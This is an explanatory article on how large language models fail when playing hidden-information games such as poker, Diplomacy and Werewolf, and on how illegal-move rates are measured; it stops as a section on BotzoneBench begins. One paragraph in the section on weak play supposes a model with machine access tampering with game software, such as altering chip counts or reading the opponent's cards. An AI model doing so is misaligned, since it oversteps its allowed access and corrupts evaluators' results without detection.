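# How reliably large language models follow the rules and track the state of games with hidden information

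## What can go wrong when a language model plays a game with hidden information?

In an imperfect-information game, at least one player must act without knowing everything that has happened so far. Poker is the best-known example. Others include Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see every hand except their own, and Werewolf, in which players hold secret roles and argue about who has which. Researchers spent decades writing specialised programs for such games, and now they also have large language models play them. These models are the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The model reads a description of the situation and writes its move as text.

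A language model can fail in ways that a specialised program does not. A conventional poker program stores its cards as data and picks from a list of permitted moves. A language model generates its reply piece by piece, and nothing guarantees that it will name a permitted move or correctly state the cards it holds. A few of the resulting errors stop the game, but the rest let it continue normally and are noticed only if someone examines the model's reasoning or compares its moves with a computed standard.

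### What a player can see, and what it has to guess

In chess, both players see the whole board and know every earlier move, which game theorists call perfect information. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data-science platform, launched Game Arena, a public site where AI models play one another, with chess in 2025. Kelly (2026) wrote in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that they added poker and Werewolf in February 2026 because decisions outside games rarely come with complete information.

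The usual form of poker in these tests is Texas hold'em, often with two players. Each player receives two private cards (the hole cards). Five shared cards are then dealt face up in three stages: three together (the flop), a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river). There is a round of betting before the flop and after each stage. If at least two players remain after the last round, they show their cards, and the player who can make the best five-card hand from their own two cards and the five shared ones wins the pot.

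Two forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, start the pot. With two players, the dealer posts the small blind, acts first before the flop and acts last in every later round. A player who faces no bet may check (pass without paying) or bet. A player who faces one may fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise. In the no-limit form, a player can bet up to all their chips, but a raise must normally add at least as much as the previous bet or raise did.

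Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, split the state of a two-player poker game into three parts: the public information (shared cards and betting), the player's own cards, and the opponent's cards. The player's observation, meaning what it is shown when it has to decide, consists of the first two. The opponent's cards are the hidden state. (Machine-learning papers also use "hidden state" for the numbers inside a neural network, which is a different thing.)

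An information set is the collection of all the situations that a player cannot tell apart when choosing a move. The player has to make one decision that covers all of them. In chess the set always contains one situation. In Kuhn poker, a miniature game with a jack, a queen and a king, each of two players gets one card. A player with the jack may be facing the queen or the king, and both situations belong to one information set. In hold'em, a player who has seen only their own two cards faces 50 unseen ones, so an opponent could have any of 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 hands. By the river, when all five shared cards are visible, the number has fallen to 990.

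Game theory usually assumes perfect recall, meaning that players remember everything they have seen and done, but a language model may not meet this assumption. If it loses track of an earlier bet, it is in effect playing from a larger information set than the one the rules gave it.

A belief is a player's set of probabilities over the possible hidden states. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) use the word in this game-theoretic sense in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* and note that it may differ from what philosophers of mind mean by believing. A player should update these probabilities in response to evidence. For example, a large bet in poker makes a strong hand more likely, but how much more depends on how often the opponent would make the same bet with a weak hand.

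### One turn, from engine to move

A program called the engine holds the game's true state and applies the rules. Software called the harness turns the game into prompts for the model and passes the model's moves back to the engine. *Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) describes a typical harness, built on OpenSpiel, Google DeepMind's open-source library of games.

At the start of a turn, the engine produces an observation for the player about to act, leaving out the hidden information. In the poker test in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), this data includes the model's own hole cards and an empty value in place of the opponent's. The harness then writes the prompt. A sample Kuhn poker prompt from Cipolina-Kun and colleagues gives the private card, the betting so far, the pot size and a numbered list of legal moves (0 to check, 1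 to bet). The hold'em prompt in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* lists the permitted actions as letters and gives the smallest and largest raises allowed.

Next the model replies. Both harnesses ask for a small structured record with one field for the reasoning and another for the action. Cipolina-Kun and colleagues ask for the reasoning first so that the model does not write it to justify a move it has already given. A parser then searches the reply for the expected pattern and extracts the action. If it finds none, the reply is a format error. Otherwise the engine either applies the move or rejects it as illegal. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a chess benchmark, sends the model a different message for each type of error. After either error, a harness may ask again or play a fallback move of its own.

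So the engine receives only a very small part of what the model wrote, which in hold'em is an action and perhaps an amount. The reasoning goes into a log, and the engine never checks it.

### One decision, six failures

Suppose a model is playing two-player no-limit hold'em with blinds of 50 and 100 chips and 20,000 chips per player, the stakes Provost and colleagues use. It has posted the big blind and holds the ace of spades and the eight of hearts. The opponent raises to 300 and the model calls. The flop is the king of spades, the eight of diamonds and the three of spades. The model checks, the opponent bets 300, and the model calls. The turn is the four of spades. The model checks, and the opponent bets 900 into a pot of 1,200.

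The model has a pair of eights, and another spade on the river would complete an ace-high flush (five cards of one suit). It may fold, call 900, or raise to any total from 1,800 to the 19,400 chips it has left.

**The reply may be unreadable.** For example, the model might write four paragraphs about the merits of calling and leave the action field blank. The parser then finds no move, and the game cannot continue until the harness handles the error, so the failure is normally noticed at once. But a lenient parser might pick the word "raise" out of a sentence that argued against raising, and the engine would then apply a legal move that the model never chose.

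**The model may choose an illegal bet size.** Suppose it faces a bet of 900 and answers with a raise to 1,500. The engine can read the reply but rejects it, because the raise adds only 600 and the rules require at least another 900. This mistake is easy to make because, in the format of Provost and colleagues, the number is the player's total bet in the round. A model that means to raise *by* 1,500 should write 2,400. Printing the permitted range in the prompt helps, but the model still has to produce a number inside it.

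**A misread card.** The model mistakes its eight of hearts for the eight of spades. With the three spades on the table, it would have a flush, so it raises to 4,000 when it really has a pair and a draw. The engine accepts the raise, which would be legal with any two cards. If the model writes "I have the flush", the log contains a state hallucination, a statement about the game that contradicts what the model was shown. If the model gives no reasons, the log shows only a large raise. Provost and colleagues found mistaken suits in all the language models they tested.

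**A wrong inference about the opponent.** This time the model reads every card correctly, decides that the opponent probably has a flush, and folds. The engine accepts the fold. Whether the inference was sound is a matter of arithmetic. With 46 cards unseen there are 1,035 possible opposing hands. Nine of the unseen cards are spades, which make 36 two-spade hands, or about 3.5% of the total. Suppose the opponent would have bet this way with 80% of its flushes and 20% of everything else. The probability of a flush then rises to

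(0.8 × 36) / (0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 999) ≈ 12.6%.

Other assumptions give other figures, but for the probability of a flush to exceed one half, the opponent would have to be nearly 28 times as likely to bet this way with a flush as without one. Fearing an *ace-high* flush would be an even more basic error, because the model holds the ace of spades.

To detect this failure, a researcher needs the model's belief and something to compare it with. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) ask the model, in a separate call at the same decision, for its probabilities over the opponent's hidden state. They compare these with the probabilities that would be correct if the opponent played an equilibrium strategy, one from which no player can gain by deviating alone. They chose games small enough to compute the correct probabilities, including Kuhn poker, which is vastly smaller than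 full hold'em.

**A model can make a move that contradicts its stated reasoning.** In poker, for example, a model writes that calling is best and that a raise would only drive out weaker hands, then raises to 2,700. The game engine accepts the raise because it receives only the move, not the reasoning. Dai and colleagues call this the "knowing-doing gap". In one of their cases, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, reasoned that it should fold a three and a ten of different suits, but then raised.

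A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its move, so the reasoning does not show that the model knew better when it moved. Kingston and colleagues caution that, in their own measure, an action that does not fit the model's stated belief may either ignore that belief or follow a different one that the model never stated.

A model can lose track of an earlier event. Here it treats the bet of 900 as the opponent's first sign of strength, although the opponent also raised before the flop and bet on the flop. The engine has a complete record of the hand, but it accepts any legal move without checking whether the model has one too. This is a failure of state tracking, which means keeping an accurate record as the game changes. The extent to which it counts as forgetting depends on the harness. The *GTO Wizard Benchmark* repeats the whole betting history in its prompt, so a model that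 overlooks an earlier bet there has misread the prompt. If a harness shows only the latest events, the model has to retain the earlier ones through the conversation so far or through private memory, which consists of notes it writes for its own later use.

The software catches the unreadable reply and the illegal bet but misses the other four errors. One error can also lead to another. For example, a model that misreads a suit can form a false belief about who is ahead, then make a raise that is consistent with its reasoning. That decision would pass a test that scored only consistency. Kingston and colleagues measure belief and action separately because a move can be consistent with a false belief or inconsistent with a correct one.

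### Weak play and tampering

A model can make a bad move without any of these failures. In the hand above, calling costs 900 chips for a chance at the 2,100 already in the pot, so leaving aside any betting on the river, calling is worthwhile if the model wins at least 30% of the time. A model that reads the cards correctly, judges correctly that it is probably behind, and folds for that reason alone plays poorly because it hasn't compared its chance of winning with that 30%, but it breaks no rule and misstates no fact. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between suboptimal actions and actions that the environment prohibits.

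A player can follow the rules of poker and still play badly. For the *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, published in March 2026, Provost and colleagues had each language model play 5,000 hands against a poker program that approximates an equilibrium, and ran a similar test on a few trivial programs. One of these folds whenever it can, so it cannot misread a card or contradict itself. It lost 64.6 big blinds per hundred hands (bb/100, the usual measure of poker results). GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting lost 16 bb/100. GPT-4, a much older model, lost 136.2, about twice as much as the program that always folds.

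Some weak play does not show up in the results. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks no rule and, against an opponent who chooses at random, loses nothing on average. An opponent who notices the habit wins every time. Provost and colleagues call this a frequency mistake, in which the move itself is sound but the player makes it too often or too seldom. Their benchmark does not measure such mistakes, because the program that models play against does not adapt to them.

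Published studies do not always classify errors this way. Dai and colleagues count as "factual misunderstanding" a case in which GPT-4o called a king and a ten of different suits a weak hand and preferred to fold, although the hand would win about 60% of the time. The model undervalued its cards rather than mistaking them for others. Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, separate these two kinds of error more clearly. They attribute the poor results of language models to a mixture of misread states, invalid actions and what they call the decision-binding problem, in which a model can explain every relevant principle of poker and still apply the wrong one to the hand it is playing. A rate of "factual errors" from one paper may therefore include decisions that another paper would classify as poor strategy.

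A model with tools that reach the machine running the game might also deliberately tamper with the software, for example by altering the stored chip counts or opening the file that contains the opponent's cards. A model that only returns text to a parser has no obvious way to do this. After tampering, every move the model made could still be legal, correctly formatted and consistent with its reasoning, so counts of illegal moves and misread cards would miss the tampering. Tests of rule-following are not designed to answer the questions this raises about security and what the model was trying to do. Bluffing does not count as tampering, since poker permits it and the werewolves in Werewolf have to deceive the villagers to win.

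## How are illegal moves detected and counted?

Illegal moves are easy to detect because the game engine rejects them, but measuring how often a model makes them is much harder. The rate depends on what the prompt contains, how the harness reads the reply, how many attempts the model gets, and which denominator the researcher uses. Studies differ on these points, so two published rates for the same model may not be comparable.

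### The effect of a legal-move list

Chess is a useful comparison because it has no hidden information, so an illegal move means the model failed to apply known rules to a known position. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 positions from games between models and asked each model for one move per position. They ran the test once with all the legal moves listed in the prompt and once without.

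Claude 3.7 Sonnet named a legal move in 68.4% of positions without the list and in 99.6% with it. The small open model Qwen3-8B went from 9.8% to 96.2%. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, went from 98.0% to 99.6%. The list cut the gap between o3 and Qwen3-8B from 88 percentage points to about 3. Even with the list, Qwen3-8B picked one of the three best moves only 13.4% of the time, slightly less often than a player choosing at random (14.8%).

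In a "blindfold" version, the models had to work out the position from only the moves played so far. DeepSeek-R1 made a legal move 94.7% of the time when given a list of legal moves and 44.6% of the time without one. Such a list reveals where many of the pieces stand, so the model has less to track. In a card game, a list of playable cards can likewise reveal part of the player's hand. A low illegal-move rate obtained with a list is therefore weak evidence that the model can track the state of the game.

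The effect of a list of legal moves can vary with the model and with how the list is provided. By default, *LLM CHESS* lets a model request the list before it plays. With this setup, o4-mini on its low reasoning setting scored 73.3% against an opponent that moved at random, on a scale where 50% means equal wins and losses. It scored 93.3% when the prompt always included the list and 86.7% when the list was unavailable. Grok 3 Mini scored 61.7% by default and 36.7% without the list. Each score is based on 30 games, so the smaller differences could be chance, but having to request the list seems to have itself hindered o4-mini.

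*ChessBench* (2026), a short note about a chess leaderboard of that name, reports a larger rise for "Claude Opus", from 8% to 73%. The note gives no model version, number of positions or retry rule, and cites only the leaderboard's pages. Its summary appeared in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, a blog post published by jonathan (2026), who credits the text to Claude Sonnet 5. Liu and colleagues also found a rise, but only one of the models they tested did worse than 73% with the list in view. The figure should not count as a finding until someone produces the underlying experiment.

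Some harnesses go beyond listing the legal actions and make an illegal reply impossible. Lucca (2026), in *Legal Is Not Good*, tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, on a new strategy game in which both players see everything. When the models wrote out their own actions, 98% of their decisions were invalid. When they had to answer with a number, the software accepted only the numbers assigned to legal actions, so no decision could be invalid. Restricted to legal actions, Llama won 10% of its games against a player choosing at random and lost 74%.

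### Strict and lenient parsing

A strict parser accepts a move only in the exact form the prompt asked for. A lenient parser also searches the rest of the reply, so it can accept sensible answers in the wrong format.

Lenient parsers differ in which move they take from a reply that contains several. The poker simulator in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) falls back on the first structured record it finds, while other parsers take the last move mentioned. If a model writes a record for a fold and then adds one for a call, the reply counts as a fold under the first rule and a call under the second.

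*Cards Against Contamination* (Alrashed, Wang and Orabona, 2026) measured how much the parser can change a result. Its benchmark, TCG-Bench, is a two-player trading-card game with hidden hands. Each player starts with 10 life points and tries to reduce the other's to zero with attackers, one-off spells and "tricks" that respond to events. The researchers published the game engine but kept the 30 evaluation cards private, so that no model could have learned from the web how to play them well. The prompt contains the rules, card descriptions, current state and available moves.

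The opponent is a simple program. For each legal move, it simulates games to the end with random play, then chooses the move with the best average result. It never sees the model's hand and substitutes a copy of its own hand in the simulations. Raising the number of simulations per move from 1 to 1,000 makes it stronger. Alrashed and colleagues tested 17 models, including versions of Qwen3, Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Mini, at six levels of difficulty and in English and Arabic. They give the total as 42,750 games in one place and 50,000 in another.

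Under strict parsing, the model must put its move between two markers and match the text of a legal move exactly. Otherwise the harness plays a random legal move. Soft parsing takes the last legal move mentioned anywhere in the reply and tolerates small misspellings. If it finds no legal move, the harness again plays a random one.

Changing the parser clearly had a large effect on win rates. Against an opponent running two simulations per move, Qwen3-235B won about 20% of its games under strict parsing and about 33% under soft parsing. Against an opponent running ten, the smaller Qwen3-30B won about 5% under strict parsing and about 15% under soft parsing. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the full results table in the same paper lists Qwen3-235B's win rate against the two-simulation opponent as 15.4%.

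The benchmark's clearest validity figures measure only whether Qwen3-32B followed the required format, which it did 89.2% of the time in English and 76.8% in Arabic. If those are shares of moves, the harness replaced at least 10.8% of the model's moves in English and 23.2% in Arabic with random ones. The model's win rate was 47.4% lower in Arabic than in English, in relative terms. Among replies from which the parser could extract a move, the gap was 31.7%, so about a third of the apparent weakness in Arabic came from formatting.

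### Retries and penalties

Harnesses differ in how many retries they allow and in what happens after the last one. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan et al., 2026), the technical report on the Google DeepMind and Kaggle platform, describes a different penalty for each of its three games. In chess, a model that fails four times to give a legal move on the same turn loses the game. In poker, a model that makes two illegal actions in a row is made to check, or to fold if it faces a bet. In Werewolf, a model whose replies remain unreadable forfeits its turn, which the rules of that version always allow.

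| Study and game | Attempts | After the last failure |
|---|---|---|
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, chess | 4 | The model loses the game |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, poker | 2 | The harness checks or folds |
| Liu and colleagues, chess matches | 6 | The model loses the game |
| *LLM CHESS* | 3 per exchange, up to 10 exchanges per move | The model loses the game |
| Alrashed and colleagues, card game | 1 | The harness plays a random legal move |
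| Lucca, strategy game | 1 | The model's turn ends |
| *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, poker | 60 if unreadable, 1 if illegal | Unreadable: the run stops with an error. Illegal: the harness calls if it can, otherwise folds |

The result of a retry also depends on the feedback the model receives after an invalid move. The chess harness in Game Arena reports only that the move was invalid. An explanation would help the model more, and a list of legal alternatives would change what the retry tests.

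A fallback move can change what a study seems to show about how a model plays. Suppose a poker model often attempts raises that are too small. Game Arena's harness would eventually turn them into checks and folds, making the model look timid. The simulator in *Behavioural Signatures* would turn many of them into calls, which keep the model in the pot. Because that study is about attitudes to risk, a call inserted by the software could be mistaken for the model's choice. The simulator's log records the action originally requested, so an analyst can tell the two apart.

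TCG-Bench has only about 3.5 legal moves per turn, so a random replacement for an illegal move will be the best available move more than a quarter of the time. In *LLM CHESS*, a model can instead forfeit the game. The average model without special training in reasoning lost 71.9% of its games by failing to give a valid action, and only 2.8% by checkmate.

Penalties also affect how many decisions there are to count. In Lucca's game, a player normally takes several actions per turn, but an invalid action ends the turn and removes the decisions that would have followed. The free-text Llama model made 3,026 decisions in 100 games, or about one per round in a game of at most 30 rounds. Forfeits remove even more decisions, because a model that forfeits on move 12 never reaches the later positions where it might have made more mistakes.

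*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), which tests models on Chinese chess, separates errors that end the game from rejections the model can recover from. Some models often forfeited early when they were shown less of the game. For these models, the paper's profile of first moves covers only the games in which the engine accepted a first move. The profile is a reasonable way to study the quality of opening moves, but it can't be used to measure how often models make legal moves.

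Some failures are not the model's mistakes. Lucca counts replies slower than 60 seconds along with illegal moves, and also counts lost connections, but only after three retries. *LLM CHESS* excludes games with such problems when the opponent moves at random but includes them when the opponent is a chess engine.

### One set of replies, seven rates

An invented example shows how much these choices can change the results. A model plays ten games of 20 decisions each, 200 in all, and may retry up to twice per decision. Its first reply is a legal move in the right format 184 times. Six first replies give a legal move in the wrong format, and the model corrects them all on the second attempt. The other ten first replies are illegal moves. The model corrects six of these on the second attempt and two on the third, but never corrects the last two. In total, it writes 220 replies, of which 16 are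 illegal moves. The ten decisions that began with an illegal move occur in four of the games, and the two that were never corrected occur in the same game.

| What the study reports | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First replies with no valid move, strict parser | 16 / 200 decisions | 8% |
| First replies with no valid move, lenient parser | 10 / 200 decisions | 5% |
| Illegal moves among all replies, strict parser | 16 / 220 replies | 7.3% |
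| Decisions still invalid after one retry | 4 / 200 decisions | 2% |
| Decisions still invalid after two retries | 2 / 200 decisions | 1% |
| Games with at least one illegal move | 4 / 10 games | 40% |
| Games with a decision never corrected | 1 / 10 games | 10% |

A paper could report any of these as the model's "illegal-move rate". The table also assumes that play continued after the failures. If the penalty had been losing the game, the second uncorrected decision would never have occurred.

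Studies also use other denominators. Li and colleagues report that their poker system needed a fallback in fewer than 0.1% of hands. A hand usually involves several decisions, so the rate per decision would be lower. In Diplomacy, a player commands many units at once, so the denominator can be single orders or whole turns.

According to a note about the ChessBench leaderboard, its "coherence" score is the share of moves that were legal multiplied by the share of games without an illegal move. This makes the score hard to interpret. A score of about 0.76 could mean that 99% of moves were legal and 77% of games had no illegal move, or that both shares were 87%.

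### From one decision to a whole game

If a model makes an illegal move with probability *p* at each decision, and a game has *n* decisions, the probability of a game without an illegal move is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

Small rates of illegal moves add up over a long game. Without a list, o3 achieved a 98.0% legal rate (*p* = 2%), which implies that about 70% of 60-decision games would include at least one illegal attempt. At *p* = 0.24%, about 13% would.

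The formula assumes that *p* is the same at every decision and that errors are independent, but neither assumption holds well in practice. In Game Arena's chess matches, retries were concentrated late in games. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning models' illegal moves in blindfold chess tended to come in longer conversations than their legal ones, probably because a longer list of moves makes the position harder to reconstruct.

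Errors can also come from a single misunderstood rule. In Lucca's game, a city can train a new unit only if its tile is empty. The prompt included this rule, but attempts to train in an occupied city still made up 75% of the invalid moves by one of the free-text models and 43% of those by the other. A city that is occupied on one turn may well be occupied on the next, so a model can repeat the mistake throughout a game. Games in which the situation never arises have none of these errors.

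The formula underestimates the share of clean games when errors are concentrated in some games. Suppose the error rate averages 2% in games of 60 decisions, but is 0.5% in nine games out of ten and 15.5% in the tenth. About 67% of games will then be clean, while the formula predicts 30%. The invented data above show the same pattern, since the formula predicts that 36% of games will be clean at an illegal-move rate of 5% over 20 decisions, but six of the ten games were clean.

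Bunching *within* games has a different effect. If every game consists of 50 decisions with no risk of error followed by ten with a 12% risk each, the average is again 2%, but only about 28% of games are error-free, slightly fewer than the formula gives. Extrapolating from partial games is the larger danger, because a researcher who stopped each game after 50 decisions would record no errors and might expect none in a full game.

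Retries have the same problem. If attempts were independent, a model that failed 5% of the time would fail three times in a row about once in 8,000 decisions. In the invented data it does so twice in 200, because a model that gets the position wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. The failure rate after retries therefore has to be measured, not calculated from the first-attempt rate.

### What a study has to disclose

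The figure that is easiest to compare across studies is the share of decisions in which the model's first reply named an illegal move, with format errors and technical failures counted separately. Retries do not change this figure directly, although penalties still affect which positions the model later faces. To interpret it, a reader needs to know the exact model and reasoning setting, whether the prompt listed the legal moves, and whether the output format ruled out illegal ones. A study that reports results after retries also has to state the number of attempts, the feedback between them, and what happens if all of them fail.

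A study that reports error rates per game should also report how many decisions each game involved and how many games ended early or were excluded. Because errors cluster, it should count the games without an error rather than estimate their share from the average error rate. Breaking errors down by type of position or stage of the game would show whether many of them are the same recurring mistake.

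Lucca's 98% and the figure of under 0.1% from Li and colleagues are hard to compare without this information. The first is a share of decisions by small models that wrote their actions freely and had no second chance after an invalid reply. The second is a share of hands, in a system that computed the viable actions in advance and forced the model to answer in a fixed structure. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about the models from the ratio between the two figures. If both studies published every prompt, raw reply and retry, as the simulator in *Behavioural Signatures* records them, a third party could rescore the replies with one parser and one denominator, though the prompts would still differ.

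## How often do models attempt illegal moves?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found illegal-move rates ranging from zero in almost 26,000 moves to about 39% of positions. Hidden information explains little of that range, because in most card and negotiation games the legality of a move depends only on what the player can see, such as its own cards, the public board and the rules. The number of conditions a legal move has to meet and how much of the checking is already done in the prompt both matter more.

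### Diplomacy: simultaneous secret orders

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each commanding the armies and fleets of a European power before the First World War. Everyone sees the whole map and every unit on it, but the other players' intentions are hidden. Before each round of movement, players exchange messages, many of them private, then secretly write orders for all their units. The orders take effect simultaneously, so a player commits to a plan without knowing whether an ally will keep a promise.

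A unit can hold (stay where it is), move to a neighbouring province, support another unit or, if it is a fleet at sea, convoy (carry) an army. Two units of equal strength that try to enter the same province block each other, so attacks usually need support. A support order is valid only for a province the supporting unit could itself move to. An army in Paris can support an attack from Marseilles into Burgundy, but not into Piedmont, because Paris borders only Burgundy of the two. A convoy needs an unbroken chain of fleets in sea areas between the army's coast and its destination. A fleet in the English Channel can carry an army from Brest to London, but a fleet in port at Brest cannot convoy.

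A valid order in Diplomacy can still have no effect. Suppose the French army in Paris supports an Italian army's attack on Burgundy, but Italy secretly sends that army somewhere else. Players call the French order void. Void orders result from the game's secrecy, while an invalid order is a mistake about a map that everyone can see.

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose models, including o3, Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, on the board game Diplomacy. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders, depending on the model. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model from Mistral with 24 billion parameters, with three rounds of negotiation before each set of orders.

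Those rates look odd because Duffy and colleagues state that the prompt lists every legal move. But the instructions for writing orders describe a shorter list, which covers only the moves of the player's own units and the support they can give one another. The model has to check the borders on the map itself to work out how to support another power's units, and helping allies this way is much of the point of negotiating.

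The list may also mislead the model. In a sample prompt for Russia, the entry for moving a fleet from Sevastopol to Armenia names two "available" supports, from Turkish units in Ankara and Smyrna. These lines show which units could help Russia, but they are written exactly like orders, and a model that copied one would be commanding a Turkish unit. The model can also make mistakes when an entry is correct, because it has to write out each order in full. For example, an order sending a fleet to Spain must specify the north or south coast.

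Long prompts probably contribute too. Duffy and colleagues replayed one turn many times with Devstral-Small in all seven seats, varying the prompt. Orders succeeded more often when a short list of the possible moves was repeated after the detailed description, and when the prompt left out orders from earlier rounds, which had tended to influence the new ones. An order that was legal last turn may be impossible once the unit has moved. This evidence is indirect because a legal attack that another unit blocks also counts as unsuccessful.

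Most models gave more invalid orders per turn as they acquired more units, partly because they had more orders to write. The exceptions were o3 and o3-pro, whose invalid orders hardly increased, so their error rate per order must have fallen.

The overall percentage probably understates how often models fail at the harder orders. Holding is always legal, and many models, especially small ones, held with more than half of their units. If half of a model's orders are holds and the engine rejects 10% of all its orders, the engine is rejecting about 20% of its other orders. The harness also prompts the model again after an invalid order and makes the unit hold if the retry fails. Duffy and colleagues do not say whether their rates count errors on first attempts or only errors that remained after a retry.

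The error rate per order also understates how many turns contain an error. If errors were independent, a player with ten units would have at least one order rejected in 46% of turns at a 6% error rate, and in 78% at a 14% rate. One rejected support order can make an attack fail, even if every other order in it was valid.

### New card games with a complete menu

The rules of Diplomacy and poker are widely available online, so a model may have learned many of them in training. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, avoided this problem with a program that generates new two-player betting games by combining decks, hidden hands, betting rounds, auctions and chances to peek at the opponent's cards. They accepted 2,000 of 12,351 generated games and picked 50 that differed as much as possible. In one of them, each player holds three cards from a deck of eight and may peek at an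 opposing card, with a 50% risk of having to pay a chip. A pair of jacks adds three points, and every king subtracts three.

Each model received the full rulebook, which ranged from about 8,600 to 39,000 characters. On every turn it also saw the events visible from its seat and a list of legal actions. A lenient parser repaired small formatting errors. If the parser still found no legal action, the engine played a random one and recorded the replacement.

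Nine models played in April and May 2026, and Shadarevian and colleagues added three newer ones in September. Across all twelve, the engine replaced 118 of 193,836 moves (0.06%). Seven models had no moves replaced, including the three added in September (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash), which made 9,631 moves between them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest rate, with 79 replacements in 23,734 moves (0.33%), followed by GPT-5.4 with 13 in 11,021 (0.12%).

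These figures show that models can choose from a list of legal moves in a game they have never seen, but they don't show whether models could work out that list from the rules. None of Llama 3.3 70B's 25,945 moves had to be replaced, yet it finished last, more than three chips per game behind the leader.

The better evidence that some models understood the new rules is how well they played. For 27 of the games, Shadarevian and colleagues could compute an equilibrium strategy, and they had models play against it. Five frontier models broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. A model that had misunderstood how hands score, or what an auction was for, would have been very unlikely to break even across so many different games.

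Some apparent failures came from the software. A parser bug turned certain legal answers into random moves, and a review found that 34 of the 50 rulebooks left out or misstated some detail of how the engine ran the game. Shadarevian and colleagues fixed the bug and replayed the affected matches where they could. They also removed matches with time-outs and other failures before counting, so the 0.06% covers only completed matches.

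Alrashed and colleagues built a card game that was also new to the models playing it. Qwen3-32B broke the required format about 11% of the time in English, but the check was strict and covered only format, so the result does not show that models cannot follow unfamiliar rules.

### Werewolf: hidden roles and few kinds of action

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, used a version of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, with three werewolves and six players on the good side. The werewolves know one another and pick a victim each night. On the good side, the seer secretly checks one player a night, the witch can save the victim or poison someone, the hunter may shoot a player when dying, and three villagers have no special power. By day the survivors speak in turn and vote to expel a player. The good side wins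 by removing every werewolf, and the werewolves win once they equal the remaining good players in number.

All nine players ran on deepseek-chat, the Chinese company DeepSeek's name for the chat model it serves. Only the game engine stored the true roles, and each agent received a text containing only what its role allowed it to know. In one set of 200 games, published in July 2026, the agents made 11,724 decisions. The harness had to substitute a safe legal action for 28 of them (0.24%), and it made no retries. Games averaged about 59 decisions, and at most 28 of the 200 games (14%) contained a substitution.

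The rate is low partly because there are few ways to make an illegal move. The game has eight kinds of action, including speaking and skipping, and the prompt lists the ones currently allowed. The model mostly has to name an eligible player, though it can still get this wrong when a tied vote restricts the choice. Many of the decisions were also speeches, which can hardly be illegal. If half the decisions were speeches, and none of the 28 failures was a speech, the rate among the remaining decisions would be about 0.5%. The failures were also counted after a clean-up step that corrected or rejected non-standard action names.

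A substitution can hurt one side more than the other. If the witch's action fails, the harness may skip it, and the good side loses a rescue or a poisoning. If one werewolf fails to name a victim, the other two can still choose one. Even a low failure rate could therefore shift results if most of the failures occurred in one role.

An action can also be legal without making sense. In a matching set of 200 games, in which agents had no outside help with their suspicions, the witch used poison 29 times, always within the rules, and 22 of those poisonings hit a member of the good side.

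Gao and colleagues wanted to examine such decisions, so they built what they call a belief layer. This is a separate program that keeps, for each agent, a probability for every role that each other player might have. It works from recorded events such as votes, deaths and claims to be the seer. Each event changes the log-odds of a role, which for a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*):

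new log-odds = old log-odds + (weight of the event × direction × credibility of its source).

Suppose a villager knows only that three of the other eight players are werewolves. Each then has a 37.5% chance of being one, or log-odds of −0.51. Someone who claims to be the seer accuses one of them. If the weight is 2, the direction is +1 (towards guilt) and the villager finds the speaker half credible, the log-odds rise by 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1 to 0.49, a probability of about 62%. The numbers in this example are invented. Gao and colleagues set the real ones by hand and do not claim that the resulting probabilities are accurate.

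In the 200 games with 28 substitutions, every agent saw a summary of these beliefs, but the agents' actions matched the layer's top-ranked target only about 21% of the time. The werewolves lower this combined figure because they know their teammates. The players a werewolf ranks as most likely to be werewolves are usually its own partners, whom it has good reason not to target. The match rate was 9% when only the werewolves received beliefs and 37% when only the good side did.

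Even 37% is hard to call a failure, because agents often had good reason to trust something else they had heard. The top-ranked suspect in those games was a werewolf 49% of the time, against about 37.5% for a random guess. A more forceful prompt to follow the layer raised the match rate only from 25% to 28%, and the good side did not win more often.

The layer's effect on results is also unclear. The good side won 20.5% of games without the belief summaries and 39% with them, using the same 200 random seeds. But the good side won more often when only the werewolves had the summaries (31%) than when only the good side had them (25%). Gao and colleagues conclude that the experiment does not show why the win rate rose, since the extra section in the prompt may itself have changed how the agents behaved.

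### Mahjong and hold'em against board games

*BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, February 2026) comes close to a direct comparison of games with and without hidden information, which would hold the models and the harness fixed. It reports 6,403 matches played by eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, against conventional game programs of graded strength. Three of the eight games hide information: two-player hold'em, Mahjong (in which four players draw and discard tiles to complete a hand) and Fight the Landlord (a Chinese card game of two players against one). The other five are chess, Reversi, Ataxx, Gomoku and noughts and crosses.

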